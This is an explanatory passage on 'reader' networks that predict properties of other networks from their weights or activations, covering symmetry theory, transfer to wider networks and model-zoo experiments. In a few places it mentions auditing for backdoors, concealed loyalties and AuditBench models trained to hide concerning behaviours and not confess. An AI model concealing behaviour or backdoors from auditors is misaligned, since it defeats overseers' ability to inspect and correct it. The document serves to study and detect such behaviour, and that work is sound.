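# Can networks trained to read other networks generalize to unseen models and questions?

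## What a reader network is and what counts as unseen

A reader network, or reader, is a neural network trained to output information about another neural network, called the target, which it takes as input. The output may be a number, such as the target's accuracy on a test, a label, such as whether the target contains a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on), or an English sentence describing what the target learned. Researchers build readers because a trained network consists of numbers, from thousands in the smallest networks to billions in a language model, and hardly any of them means anything by itself.

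Researchers train a reader on targets about which they already know the right answer, often because they planted it, and adjust the reader until its reports match. Its practical use is on targets about which nobody knows the answer. Someone auditing a language model for a concealed loyalty, for example, cannot have put that loyalty, correctly labelled, into the reader's training data, because they would already know about it. A reader is therefore useful to an auditor only as far as it works beyond its training examples.

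### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A network's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are learned during training and stay fixed afterwards. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers this produces at each layer are called activations, and they change with the input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and it changes as it passes through the model's layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds two updates to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's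 vector separately. The vector halfway through the model is therefore the token's original vector plus every update so far, which makes the middle layers a natural place to collect activations.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on narrower data, to change how it behaves. Of the common methods, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses the fewest resources. It leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has almost 17 million entries, a correction of rank r = 8 takes 65,536 numbers. Together, these corrections form a LoRA adapter. People share adapters as small files, often with poor documentation, and Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T* that the file may then be the only reliable evidence of what the adapter does.

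### Three ways to feed a target to a reader

A weight reader takes as input the target's parameters, or the change that fine-tuning made to them. The crudest version uses summary statistics. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) described each small image classifier by 56 numbers: the mean, the variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases in each of four layers. A predictor built on those numbers beat one built on all 4,970 parameters.

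Later weight readers keep the individual weights and turn them into either a graph or a sequence of tokens. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) describe the graph version in detail in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*. Every neuron becomes a node carrying its bias, and every weight becomes an edge. The reader passes messages along the edges in both directions for several rounds, then pools the nodes into one prediction. Because the same small functions run at every node, the reader accepts a target network of any width. The token version cuts each weight matrix into rows and each row into fixed-length pieces, which a transformer processes much as it would words. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) applies this version to networks of many designs from public repositories.

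Both versions have to handle permutation symmetry, meaning that reordering a layer's hidden neurons changes the list of weights but not the function. A graph handles this by construction, but it can be large. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) count about 84,000 neuron nodes in a transformer with 85 million parameters, and they group these into 301 larger units to keep the computation manageable. LoRA adapters add another ambiguity, because infinitely many pairs (B, A) have the same product ΔW. W2T removes it by rewriting the product in a standard form, a sum of r components that each have an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Each component then becomes one token.

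An activation reader works on what the target computes while processing a particular text. Researchers run the target on the text, record the residual stream at some layer and insert the recorded vectors into a second language model, along with a question in ordinary words. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) make training data by instructing a target to imagine it is a pirate and then asking it what colour the sky is. The reader starts as a copy of the target. It receives the activations and a question about how the assistant will speak, and is trained to answer "Like a pirate". In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the reader a prompt with placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they replace the reader's activation h with h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, where v is the vector from the target. The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation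 it is added to, whatever layer or model it came from.

The third route replaces the separate reader with a single LoRA adapter that makes a model describe its own behaviour. Researchers fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and train the adapter across these copies. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled it up in *Introspection Adapters*. If M is the base model, Δᵢ the change that gave copy i its behaviour and A the adapter, each training step prompts M + Δᵢ + A to describe its behaviour and adjusts only A to make the true description more probable. In *Introspection Adapters*, one training copy mentions tidal pools in any context, and another introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling. The adapter receives Δᵢ indirectly,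 through its effect on the model's computation, but it learns from pairs of network and answer as the other readers do.

Work on readers began with weights. Unterthiner and colleagues showed in 2020 that weights alone predict an image classifier's accuracy. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the first readers took raw parameters as input, and designs that respect permutation symmetry, including graph readers, followed from about 2023. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024) replaced the fixed-length list of weights, which had tied each reader to one architecture, with a sequence of tokens. For activations, a 2024 method called Patchscopes inserted activation vectors into a language model that had not been trained for the task. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues posted the first version of LatentQA, which trained the model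 to answer free-form questions about the vectors. Goel and colleagues extended free-form answers to weight changes in October 2025.

### Two scales of "unseen"

A test case can differ from a reader's training data in the network or in the question, and a result for one kind of difference is weak evidence about the other. The smallest change to a question is a rewording, which is easy to overlook. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that gave an activation oracle (a reader of the kind Karvonen and colleagues train) the same activations with differently worded questions. "What answer is this model going to give?" produced 2 correct answers out of 16, and "What is the model recommending?" produced 7 out of 16. The largest change to the network is a switch to another model family, where vectors may differ in length and one model's coordinates do not correspond to another's.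 *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) addresses this with one shared reader and a translating adapter for each family.

| Scale | What is unseen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Another network from the same recipe | Unterthiner and colleagues train a predictor on half of a collection of 30,000 small image classifiers and test it on the other half |
| Target | A fine-tuned variant of a known base model | Karvonen and colleagues train a reader on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT and test it on 20 variants fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it |
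| Target | New training data | Unterthiner and colleagues take a predictor built on classifiers of everyday objects and rank classifiers of house numbers with it |
| Target | A new size or architecture | Kozyra and Bronstein keep whole transformer architectures out of training, including some larger than any the reader trained on |
| Target | A new model family | *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reuses one reader across families, with a new adapter for each |
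| Question | A rewording | *Committed Before Reasoning* changes only the phrasing of a question about the target's coming answer |
| Question | A new topic of a known kind | Goel and colleagues train on 4,660 models with one hidden topic each and test on 100 models with other topics |
| Question | A new kind of question | Karvonen and colleagues train on questions about instructions, yes-or-no classification and guessing nearby text, then ask what fine-tuning changed in a model |

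The rungs are only roughly in order of difficulty. Ma and colleagues report strong results on targets up to 42 times wider than those in training, provided that the targets were initialised and trained under a particular scaling rule, so a large change of size can be easier than a modest change of data. Difficulty also varies within some rungs. When a reader predicts the subject area of a fine-tuned model, success is harder to explain by memorisation if the model's dataset was absent from the reader's training. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tests this case, using new datasets from familiar subject areas.

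Not every reader has both scales. A predictor that outputs a single number always answers the same question, so only its targets can be new. The adapters of Goel and colleagues come close to this, because each is trained and tested on one fixed question, such as which topic the model was trained on. In the table, a held-out topic still counts as a change on the question scale, since the reader never had to produce that answer in training. The target is new too. Many experiments change both scales at once in this way, and when a reader fails such a test, the score alone does not show which change caused the failure.

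Auditors usually know the base model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) formalises this setting by writing a target's weights as θ₀ + τ, where θ₀ is the familiar base and τ is the change made by fine-tuning. The task is to describe an unfamiliar τ, which puts the target on the second rung. The secret could be anywhere on the question scale. AuditBench, a collection of 56 models on which Shenoy and colleagues test their adapter, is closer to an auditor's situation than a test on a held-out topic. Its builders gave each model one of 14 concerning behaviours and then trained it not to confess, using methods that were not used on the adapter's own training models.

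### How researchers score a reader

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it should be compared with the rate expected from guessing. Guessing gets half of balanced yes-or-no questions right but almost no secret words. Karvonen and colleagues report 21% accuracy on secret words, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for interpreting the model's internals. That result is well above guessing, though 21% would be below it on a balanced yes-or-no task.

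Numerical predictions are usually scored by R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reader's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect reader scores 1, and one no better than the constant guess scores 0 or less. R-squared falls when a reader gets the general level wrong, even if it ranks the networks correctly, and this matters once the training data change. Most of Unterthiner and colleagues' classifiers of handwritten digits exceed 60% accuracy, while their best object classifier reaches 56%, so a predictor fitted to one group misjudges the level of the other. For such transfers they use Kendall's tau, which compares all pairs of networks and runs from −1 (every pair in the wrong order) through 0 (random) to 1 (every pair in the right order).

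AUROC suits detectors that output a degree of suspicion. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Han, Neri and colleagues trained readers to tell which emotions featured in the text behind a LoRA adapter. W2T scored 0.61, while four competing designs scored between 0.48 and 0.52, close to guessing. On adapters for generating pictures of faces, W2T reached 0.90. All of these figures come from the easiest test of generalization, in which the training and test adapters are drawn from the same collection.

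Free-form reports can't be scored by exact match, so researchers ask another language model to grade them against the known truth. The scores are not comparable across experiments. Goel and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 5 for how close a guessed topic is to the true one. Karvonen and colleagues also grade out of 5 when they ask what fine-tuning changed, but a 2 on their scale already means that the reader found the right subject area. On AuditBench, an investigating agent equipped with the reader submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them fits, which is more lenient than measuring the accuracy of a single answer.

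### Why a held-out test from the same recipe says little

The standard check in machine learning is to set aside random examples before training and test on those. For reader networks, this measures the average error on networks from the recipe that produced the training set, with no guarantee for networks from any other recipe. Ma and colleagues observe that most earlier weight readers were trained on networks of one or a few fixed sizes and tested only this way.

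Among networks trained with one recipe, several properties are often correlated, and a reader can score well by tracking the wrong one. The small classifiers of Unterthiner and colleagues hardly overfit, so their accuracies on training images and new images were nearly equal, and no held-out test in that collection could have shown which of the two the predictor tracked. The researchers then applied the predictor to much larger networks, where the two accuracies differ. Its rankings agreed slightly better with training accuracy (tau of 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50 for three widths) than with accuracy on new images (0.28, 0.59 and 0.32). Activation readers have a similar problem, called text inversion, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes as inferring the surrounding text and answering from that.

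A second problem is that a random split puts near-duplicate networks in both the training and test sets, because researchers often train several networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Unterthiner and colleagues found that in one earlier collection, the gap between training and test performance varied by orders of magnitude less among networks that differed only in seed than across the whole collection. A reader could score well there by recognising networks with the same settings. The team used one seed per setting to avoid this.

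Even with that precaution, the held-out score gave little indication of how much accuracy would drop on the higher rungs. The best predictors reached an R-squared above 0.98 and a tau between 0.85 and 0.93 on every collection. Tau fell to between 0.60 and 0.80 on classifiers trained on other image sets, and lower still on the larger networks, though the rankings remained well above chance.

The results of Goel and colleagues are stranger, because their method generalized to a new type of trigger but not to a new task. Their adapter averaged 4.76 out of 5 on held-out topics when the trigger was a numerical code at the start of the user's message, and 4.66 when it was an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from training. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless at summarising the news stories on which other models had been fine-tuned, and one trained to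 summarise the stories was essentially useless at naming hidden topics.

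## Theory: symmetries of weights and transfer across network sizes

Theory can sometimes give a guarantee, while a held-out test only estimates average error. A designer can build a reader that provably gives the same answer for two networks that have different weights but compute the same function. Newer results extend this guarantee to networks wider than any the reader trained on, but only if the wider networks' training relates to the narrow networks' training in certain ways.

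### One function, many lists of weights

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output computes the function f(x) = 2 relu(x) + 5 relu(−x), where relu(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. For example, f(3) = 6 and f(−3) = 15. One hidden neuron has input weight 1 and output weight 2, the other has input weight −1 and output weight 5, and every bias is 0. The table shows three changes to this network, each applied on top of the previous one.

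| Change | Input weights | Output weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1 | 2, 5 | 31 |
| Swap the two neurons | −1, 1 | 5, 2 | 31 |
| Multiply one input weight by 4, divide its output weight by 4 | −1, 4 | 5, 0.5 | 42.25 |
| Duplicate both neurons, halve the output weights | −1, −1, 4, 4 | 2.5, 2.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 46.625 |

All four networks compute f. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the function because the output neuron adds its inputs, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. This is permutation symmetry. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ orderings, all of which compute the same function. The factor of 4 works because relu(4x) = 4 relu(x), and any positive factor would work too. This is scale symmetry, and the factors it allows depend on the activation function. With tanh, for instance, only flipping the signs of both the incoming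 and outgoing weights preserves the function. The ambiguity of LoRA factors is a related symmetry.

Duplicating a neuron preserves the network's function because two copies at half strength add up to the original. Unlike swapping and rescaling, duplication changes the size of the network, so it connects narrow networks to wide ones. This matters when the target is wider than any network in the reader's training data.

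### Building the symmetries into a reader

A reader that takes the raw list of weights as input has to learn from examples that the four rows of the table are equivalent. Designers prefer to build this in, and can do so in several ways.

One is to restrict the reader's layers. Write uᵢ for the input weight of hidden neuron i and vᵢ for its output weight. A layer may compute a new value for each neuron as

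a·uᵢ + b·vᵢ + c·(sum of all u) + d·(sum of all v),

with the same learned coefficients a, b, c and d for every neuron. Set a = b = d = 1 and c = 0. The original network then gives 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 for its first neuron and −1 + 5 + 7 = 11 for its second, and the swapped network gives 11 and 10. Reordering the input has reordered the output in the same way, which is what equivariant means. A reader stacks several such layers with nonlinear functions between them, and a final average over the neurons gives one answer that does not depend on their order. Deep Weight Space networks and neural functional networks, both from 2023, follow this plan, and the literature often calls such readers neural functionals. In deeper targets the layers also use the row and column averages of each weight matrix. Ma and colleagues describe these readers as defined only for one fixed width and depth.

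Graph metanetworks, the graph readers of the previous section, drop that restriction. Write hᵢ for the feature vector of neuron i, at first a learned function of its bias, and eⱼᵢ for that of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, at first a learned function of its weight. One round of message passing computes:

- forward message from j to i: ψ_m(eⱼᵢ, hⱼ)
- backward message from k to i, where k is in the following layer: ψ_b(eᵢₖ, hₖ)
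- new neuron feature: hᵢ ← ψ_h(hᵢ, sum of forward messages, sum of backward messages)
- new connection feature: eⱼᵢ ← ψ_u(eⱼᵢ, hⱼ, hᵢ)

After the last round comes the readout:

prediction = ρ(sum over all neurons i of ψ_r(hᵢ)).

Every ψ and the final ρ are small learned networks, shared across the graph. In the example, the output neuron sums one message from each hidden neuron. Swapping two hidden neurons changes only the order of the terms, so the prediction stays exactly the same.

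Rescaling, however, replaces the connection weights 1 and 2 with 4 and 0.5, and nothing in these formulas cancels the change. A variant called ScaleGMN adds scale symmetry through specially constrained functions. Its two-directional version needs the reciprocal of each weight for backward messages. Ma and colleagues left that version out of their experiments on image classifiers because reciprocals of tiny weights caused numerical overflow.

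Two other approaches don't change the reader's architecture. Researchers can train the reader on reordered copies of each target, keeping the correct answer the same. This works with any architecture, but the reader sees only a tiny fraction of the 7 × 10⁷⁰ orderings, and its answers agree across orderings approximately at best. Researchers can also give the reader the target's responses to chosen probe inputs instead of its weights. All four networks in the table output 6 for 3 and 15 for −3, so the symmetries disappear. But probes reveal only the parts of the target they activate. If all the probes are positive, f gives the same responses as 2 relu(x), and a reader could not detect the second term. Similarly, a reader can miss a backdoor if no probe contains its trigger.

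Transformers have more complicated symmetries, which Kozyra and Bronstein work out for attention. Each attention head compares query and key vectors by a dot product, so reordering the coordinates of both in the same way has no effect. The coordinates of value vectors can be reordered independently, and whole heads can be swapped. The additions along the residual stream require every layer connected to it to use the same ordering. These symmetries are easy to get wrong when worked out by hand. An earlier graph design combined query, key and value weights into a single connection feature without recording which head they belonged to. According to Kozyra and Bronstein, that design treats some reorderings that change the network's function as harmless, and excludes some that are harmless. The first mistake is more damaging because a reader network with a false symmetry must give equal answers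 for networks that behave differently.

Their software derives the symmetries automatically from a model's code, and every relabelling it accepts provably preserves the model's function. It leaves out symmetries that are continuous changes of basis, and it rejects models with rotary position embeddings, which many current language models use.

### What such readers can represent

A reader that ignores the order of neurons might lose information it needs. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) study how much is lost in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*. Their targets are MLPs, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer, and all targets share one fixed architecture. They compare six published designs, including Deep Weight Space networks, neural functional networks and graph metanetworks. Five of the six can approximate the same set of maps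 from weights to answers. The sixth, the attention-based neural functional transformer, matches the others when no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. On this evidence, the choice among these designs affects how easily a reader trains and how much computation it needs, but has hardly any effect on which maps a sufficiently large reader could approximate.

How much these readers can compute depends on the question. Dayan and colleagues prove that they can approximate any answer that depends only on the function the target computes and varies continuously with that function. For any closed and bounded set of weights and any error tolerance, some reader stays within the tolerance on the whole set. The proof starts from an earlier result that such readers can imitate the target's computation on any chosen input. So if two networks compute different functions, at least one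 reader gives them different answers. A general theorem then shows that readers that can tell functions apart in this way can also approximate any such continuous answer.

Some questions are about the weights themselves. The sum of squared weights in the table, for example, stays at 31 under the swap but rises to 42.25 and then 46.625 while the function remains f. The curvature of the training loss around a network's weights is a more useful example, since it can help estimate a model's uncertainty. Dayan and colleagues find that the readers can fail on questions like these. They construct two networks that message passing cannot distinguish, even though their second-layer weight matrices have different ranks.

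For example, two hidden layers of four neurons can have equal biases, with each neuron connected by weight 1 to exactly two neurons in the other layer. The connections can form either two separate groups of four neurons or a single ring through all eight. The weight matrix has rank 2 for the two groups and rank 3 for the ring. But in both arrangements, all neurons in a layer receive the same messages in every round, so the features and the prediction are the same for both.

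Distinct biases remove the problem, because a reader can use them to tell neurons apart. It can in effect sort each layer by bias, list the weights in that order and compute any continuous function of the list. Dayan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the readers can approximate every continuous quantity unaffected by reordering the neurons. Trained networks nearly always meet the condition, since exact ties between biases have probability zero under ordinary continuous initialisation. The example network does not, because both its biases are 0, but its neurons differ in their input weights, and the theory extends to other ways of telling neurons apart. Heavy quantisation, which rounds weights to a few possible values, makes ties more common, and Dayan and colleagues warn that the guarantee may then fail.

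They sketch how these results extend to readers of transformer weights. They also treat networks that output edited weights, where a fixed architecture imposes a further limit. All of these results concern whether a suitable reader exists, not whether training would find it or how many example targets that would take.

Symmetry narrows that gap only slightly. If a reader gives the right answer for f and its architecture respects permutation symmetry, it also gives the right answer for the swapped version, even without training on it. Changing the output weight from 5 to 6, however, gives a new function, 2 relu(x) + 6 relu(−x), that no symmetry relates to f. The reader's answer for this function depends entirely on what training happened to produce. Every unseen target of practical interest is a new function in this sense, including the same base model with a different hidden behaviour. Built-in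 symmetry saves a reader from learning the same fact many times, which can make it more accurate for a given amount of data, but it does not guarantee correct answers about facts absent from the data.

### Making predictions carry over to wider networks

Ordinary graph metanetworks accept target networks of any width, but their design doesn't ensure sensible predictions at widths absent from training. Ma and colleagues set out to change that. A metanetwork that could learn from narrow networks and work on wide ones would be valuable, because wide networks are expensive to train and therefore rare.

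Their starting point is duplication. In general, replacing each neuron in one layer with k copies preserves the function if the next layer divides its incoming weights by k. A reader for functions should give the same answer before and after, and Ma and colleagues show that three changes to a graph metanetwork are enough:

- Multiply each weight by its fan-in, the number of neurons in the layer it comes from.
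- Average the incoming messages instead of adding them.
- Average the final features within each hidden layer instead of adding them over the whole network.

The last two rows of the table show why the changes are necessary. The output weights are 5 and 0.5 before duplication, and 2.5, 2.5, 0.25 and 0.25 afterwards. Their sum is 5.5 both times, so a reader that only added up weights would not need the changes. But readers apply nonlinear functions to the weights first. If the function is squaring, the sum falls from 25.25 to 12.625. With the changes, multiplying the original weights by their fan-in of 2 gives 10 and 1, and multiplying the duplicated weights by their fan-in of 4 gives 10, 10, 1 and 1. The average of the squares is then 50.5 in both cases. The same holds for any other function, because duplication now only repeats every value equally often, which leaves the average unchanged.

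At any single width, these changes don't reduce what the reader can represent. Ma and colleagues also checked them numerically on untrained readers. With all three changes, duplicating a target's neurons changed the reader's output by at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. With any one of them left out, duplication changed the output by between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.67.

Splitting each outgoing weight evenly between two copies of a neuron is only one way to widen a network. The output neuron could instead put the whole weight on one copy and zero on the other, so that the weights become 5, 0, 0.5 and 0. Both copies carry the same activation, so the function is still f. But the rescaled weights are now 20, 0, 2 and 0, and the average of their squares is 101 instead of 50.5. Invariance to even splits is therefore too narrow a requirement, since this average meets it but still changes when the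 function does not.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers train wide networks from random starting points, which never produces exactly the network they would get by duplicating a narrow one's neurons. For a prediction to carry over, the reader has to be continuous, meaning that it gives nearly the same answer for networks with nearly the same function. Whether two networks count as close depends on how one measures the distance between their weights, and the improved reader uses the wrong measure.

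For example, an n × n hidden weight matrix can have entries that are all +1/n or −1/n, with the signs arranged so that the rows are perpendicular. The positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so the matrix shrinks any vector by a factor of √n. As n grows, the network's function approaches that of a network with all weights zero. After the fan-in rescaling, however, every entry is +1 or −1, whatever the width. A reader that averages the absolute values of the rescaled entries outputs exactly 1 for each of these networks and 0 for the all-zero network, although their functions become almost identical.

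Ma and colleagues fix both problems with what they call the matrix-product version. It removes the learned functions of individual weights and lets each weight act only by multiplication. The message from neuron j to neuron i becomes

(fan-in × Wᵢⱼ) · A · hⱼ,

where A is a learned matrix. Averaging cancels the fan-in, so neuron i receives the sum over j of Wᵢⱼ A hⱼ. This is how the target itself uses its weights: it multiplies them by the values arriving from the previous layer and adds up the results. Uneven copies now cause no difficulty, since 5h + 0h equals 2.5h + 2.5h. The relevant distance between two weight matrices becomes the spectral norm of their difference, the largest factor by which that difference can stretch a vector. The target's function is continuous in the same measure.

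As n rose from 16 to 256, the difference between the untrained matrix-product reader's outputs for the ±1/n matrix and for the all-zero network shrank by a factor of 16. For the version with only the three changes, the difference stayed at about 0.005.

The restriction probably makes the reader less expressive at any fixed width, though Ma and colleagues found no loss of performance in their experiments. The reader is fully invariant to uneven copies only if messages travel forwards. If messages travel in both directions, the copies must also share their outgoing weights evenly for this invariance to hold.

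They also considered relating widths by adding neurons that do nothing, which preserves the function too if the activation function sends 0 to 0. They decided against it because no neuron in a trained wide network is idle, and they show that their readers cannot respect both kinds of widening at once.

### Which wide networks resemble narrow ones

A continuous reader gives similar outputs for similar networks. Whether independently trained networks of different widths are similar depends on the parameterization, which is the rule for how the size of the initial weights and the learning rates change with width. The table compares the PyTorch library's default rule, known as the standard parameterization, with the maximal-update parameterization (μP) for training with the AdamW optimizer. It omits constants that do not depend on width.

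| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden layer to hidden layer | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1 | 1/fan-in |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² | 1 | 1/fan-in |

The last row of the table shows the difference before training begins. With 100 hidden neurons, the standard rule gives output weights a typical size of 0.1, which the reader's fan-in rescaling turns into 10. With 10,000 neurons, the typical weight is 0.01 and the rescaled one is 100. The rescaled weights thus keep growing with width under the standard rule, while under μP their typical size is 1 at both widths. If a μP target has one hidden layer, its rescaled neurons start as independent draws from the same distribution at every width, and a wider network has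 more draws. With the learning rates in the table, this distribution changes during training but depends less and less on width as networks grow.

μP places no restriction on a network of any single width, because the constants can always be set so that both rules agree there. A reader's training collection can therefore come from an ordinary recipe. The rule then specifies which wider networks the guarantee covers.

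Ma and colleagues prove two theorems about the gap between a reader's expected error at its training width n and its expected error at the larger width where it does worst. In both theorems, the targets at every width have the same data, optimizer, number of training steps and distribution of settings such as weight decay, with learning rates and initial weights scaled by μP.

The theorem for MLPs with one hidden layer assumes that the right answer depends only on the target's function, and that a small change in the function changes the answer by a proportionately small amount. It also assumes this smoothness of the error measure and the parts of the reader. Under these assumptions, the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. This holds for the matrix-product reader and also for the simpler version with the three changes, because the two notions of distance do not conflict when there is one hidden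 layer.

That argument fails for deeper networks. If someone doubles a hidden layer of n neurons by copying them, the enlarged weight matrix sends at least n of its 2n independent directions to zero. A freshly initialised matrix of the same size keeps more than n of them well away from zero, so the two matrices stay a fixed distance apart however wide the networks become. Nobody knows whether training removes this obstacle.

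The theorem for MLPs of any fixed depth is proved without measuring that distance. The matrix-product reader only multiplies the target's weight matrices by vectors, applies simple functions and takes averages. Training the target consists of the same operations, so training followed by reading is one long computation, and an existing theory describes how such computations behave as width grows. The theorem covers only the matrix-product reader and again assumes a smooth error measure. It also requires that the right answer can be represented exactly by a matrix-product reader or computed by a fixed, finite set of smooth operations on the target's weights. Under these assumptions, the gap shrinks to zero uniformly over any closed and bounded set of reader parameters.

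A reader can have a small gap and still have a large error, since both theorems hold if it performs equally poorly at its training width and at larger ones. Both results are also limits, so they do not establish how large n must be in practice. The one-hidden-layer proof requires an activation function with a continuous derivative, which formally excludes relu. The any-depth theorem covers a target's score on a fixed set of test inputs if the score varies smoothly, but accuracy jumps whenever a prediction flips. Ma and colleagues think the conditions on training merely simplify the proof and can probably be removed. Their experiments, which involve relu networks and accuracy, go somewhat beyond what they have proved so far.

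### Tests at up to 42 times the training width

One set of experiments uses small networks that each store a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its brightness. The reader has to name what the image shows from the weights alone. Ma and colleagues trained readers for handwritten digits on 51,000 of these networks, each with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, and tested them at widths up to 1,024, 42.7 times the training width. They trained readers for pictures of clothing on 56,000 networks of width 32 and also tested them at widths up to 1,024. No image appears at more than one width, so recognising a familiar image cannot help.

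The other set repeats a task from Unterthiner and colleagues: predicting the accuracy of a small convolutional network, which classifies images by sliding learned filters over them. Ma and colleagues trained the readers on 8,000 classifiers with 16 filters per layer and tested them on classifiers with up to 512, 32 times as many. The classifiers come in two collections, one for everyday objects and one for house numbers. At every width, Ma and colleagues made one set of target classifiers under the standard rule and one under μP. The two rules are identical at the training width, so the same trained reader can be tested on both sets.

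In a preliminary check, they widened networks by copying neurons, and the results matched the theory exactly. Both modified readers kept the same scores when every neuron was copied the same number of times, but only the matrix-product reader with forward messages did so when some neurons were copied more than others.

The most important test used independently trained networks. On all four datasets, the unmodified reader did worst at large widths, the version with the three changes did better, and the matrix-product version did best. Every reader did much better on μP targets than on standard ones. Only the matrix-product reader on μP targets kept an almost constant score across the whole range of widths, including on digit networks 42 times the training width. Scores visibly declined when either the matrix products or μP was removed.

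On μP object classifiers with 512 filters, the unmodified forward ScaleGMN ranked the networks well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.761, but its R-squared was −1.450 because its predictions were on the wrong scale. Shifting and stretching them optimally would have raised R-squared to 0.682. With the three changes, tau was practically the same at 0.756, but R-squared rose to 0.714 without any such correction. The changes therefore made the predictions much more useful for estimating a network's actual accuracy, but not for picking the best network from a pool. Under the standard rule, the plain forward graph metanetwork did poorly at both ranking the classifiers and predicting their accuracy, and the three changes did not fix this.

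μP has an advantage partly because the wide target networks it produces are easier test cases. The table shows how much the test networks differ from the reader's training networks under each of the two rules.

| Measure | Rule | Training width | Width 128 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit networks that reproduce their image badly | Standard | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
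| | μP | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clothing networks that reproduce their image badly | Standard | 5.9% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 19.5% |
| | μP | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Rise in median accuracy, object classifiers | Standard | 0 | 11.2 points | 15.4 points | not tested |
| | μP | 0 | 5.3 points | 6.2 points | not tested |
| Rise in median accuracy, house-number classifiers | Standard | 0 | 13.0 points | 19.7 points | not tested |
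| | μP | 0 | 0.0 points | 0.2 points | not tested |

At width 1,024 under the standard rule, nearly a fifth of the clothing networks no longer store their picture properly, so no reader could be expected to classify all of them. But poor targets don't fully explain the decline, because the readers also got worse on the digit networks, whose images at that width are almost as sharp as at the training width (29.5 against 30.2 decibels on a standard measure of image quality). In the accuracy task, the correct answers themselves shift with width. Among object classifiers with 512 filters, 68% of the standard ones have accuracies within the range that covers nearly all of the training classifiers, compared with 86% of the μP ones. A reader on μP targets therefore rarely has to predict a value outside the range it saw in training, which makes a flat curve easier to achieve.

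### Cases the guarantees leave out

These results address only changes in width. Layers can also be added without changing a network's function, but Ma and colleagues do not know whether comparably simple changes could make a reader invariant to such additions. Their experiments cover MLPs and small convolutional networks, and their theorems cover only MLPs. For transformers, Kozyra and Bronstein handle attention correctly, which ensures that a reader gives equal answers for relabelled copies of one model, but claims about larger transformers have to rest on experiments.

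The conditions on training are the most restrictive in practice. Both theorems require the same number of training steps at every width, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer. The theorems also rule out stopping a run when its validation score stops improving, because the length of training would then depend on the run. Above all, they require the wide and narrow networks to be trained with one recipe, scaled by a known rule. Ma and colleagues argue that some such requirement is unavoidable, since a reader can learn nothing about wide networks from narrow ones if the two are trained in unrelated ways. Two public models of different sizes typically differ in data, training length and often architecture, so neither theorem applies to such a pair.

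## Experiments on collections of trained networks

For networks that no theorem covers, evidence must come from experiments. Researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks, or gather public ones, to form a collection called a model zoo. They label each network with a known property, such as its accuracy or the classes in its training data, then train a reader on some of the networks and test it on the rest. Model zoos are useful because researchers can make the test networks differ from the reader's training networks in one chosen respect, such as the images used to train them.

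### Small image classifiers

In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues introduced a design that later studies followed. They trained 120,000 small convolutional classifiers, about 30,000 for each of four image sets: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers. All the networks had the same architecture, but the team varied the optimizer, the learning rate, the share of the training data used and several other settings. Their best predictor, a set of decision trees using summary statistics, had an R-squared above 0.98.

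A predictor given only the training settings, without the weights, achieved much of that score, reaching between 0.92 and 0.94, although no single setting was much use alone. Many of the networks had also failed to train and stayed near the 10% accuracy of guessing, and such failures are easy to spot. Among the object classifiers trained with the optimizers Adam and RMSProp, the largest bias in the final layer was above 0.1 in every network that had learned and below 0.1 in every network that had not. All biases started at zero, so the largest one is a rough measure of how far training had moved them. A cue like that doesn't depend on the images, which may be why the predictor that reads weights could still rank networks when the image set changed. It transferred best from digits to objects, with a Kendall's tau of 0.80, and worst from house numbers to digits, with 0.60.

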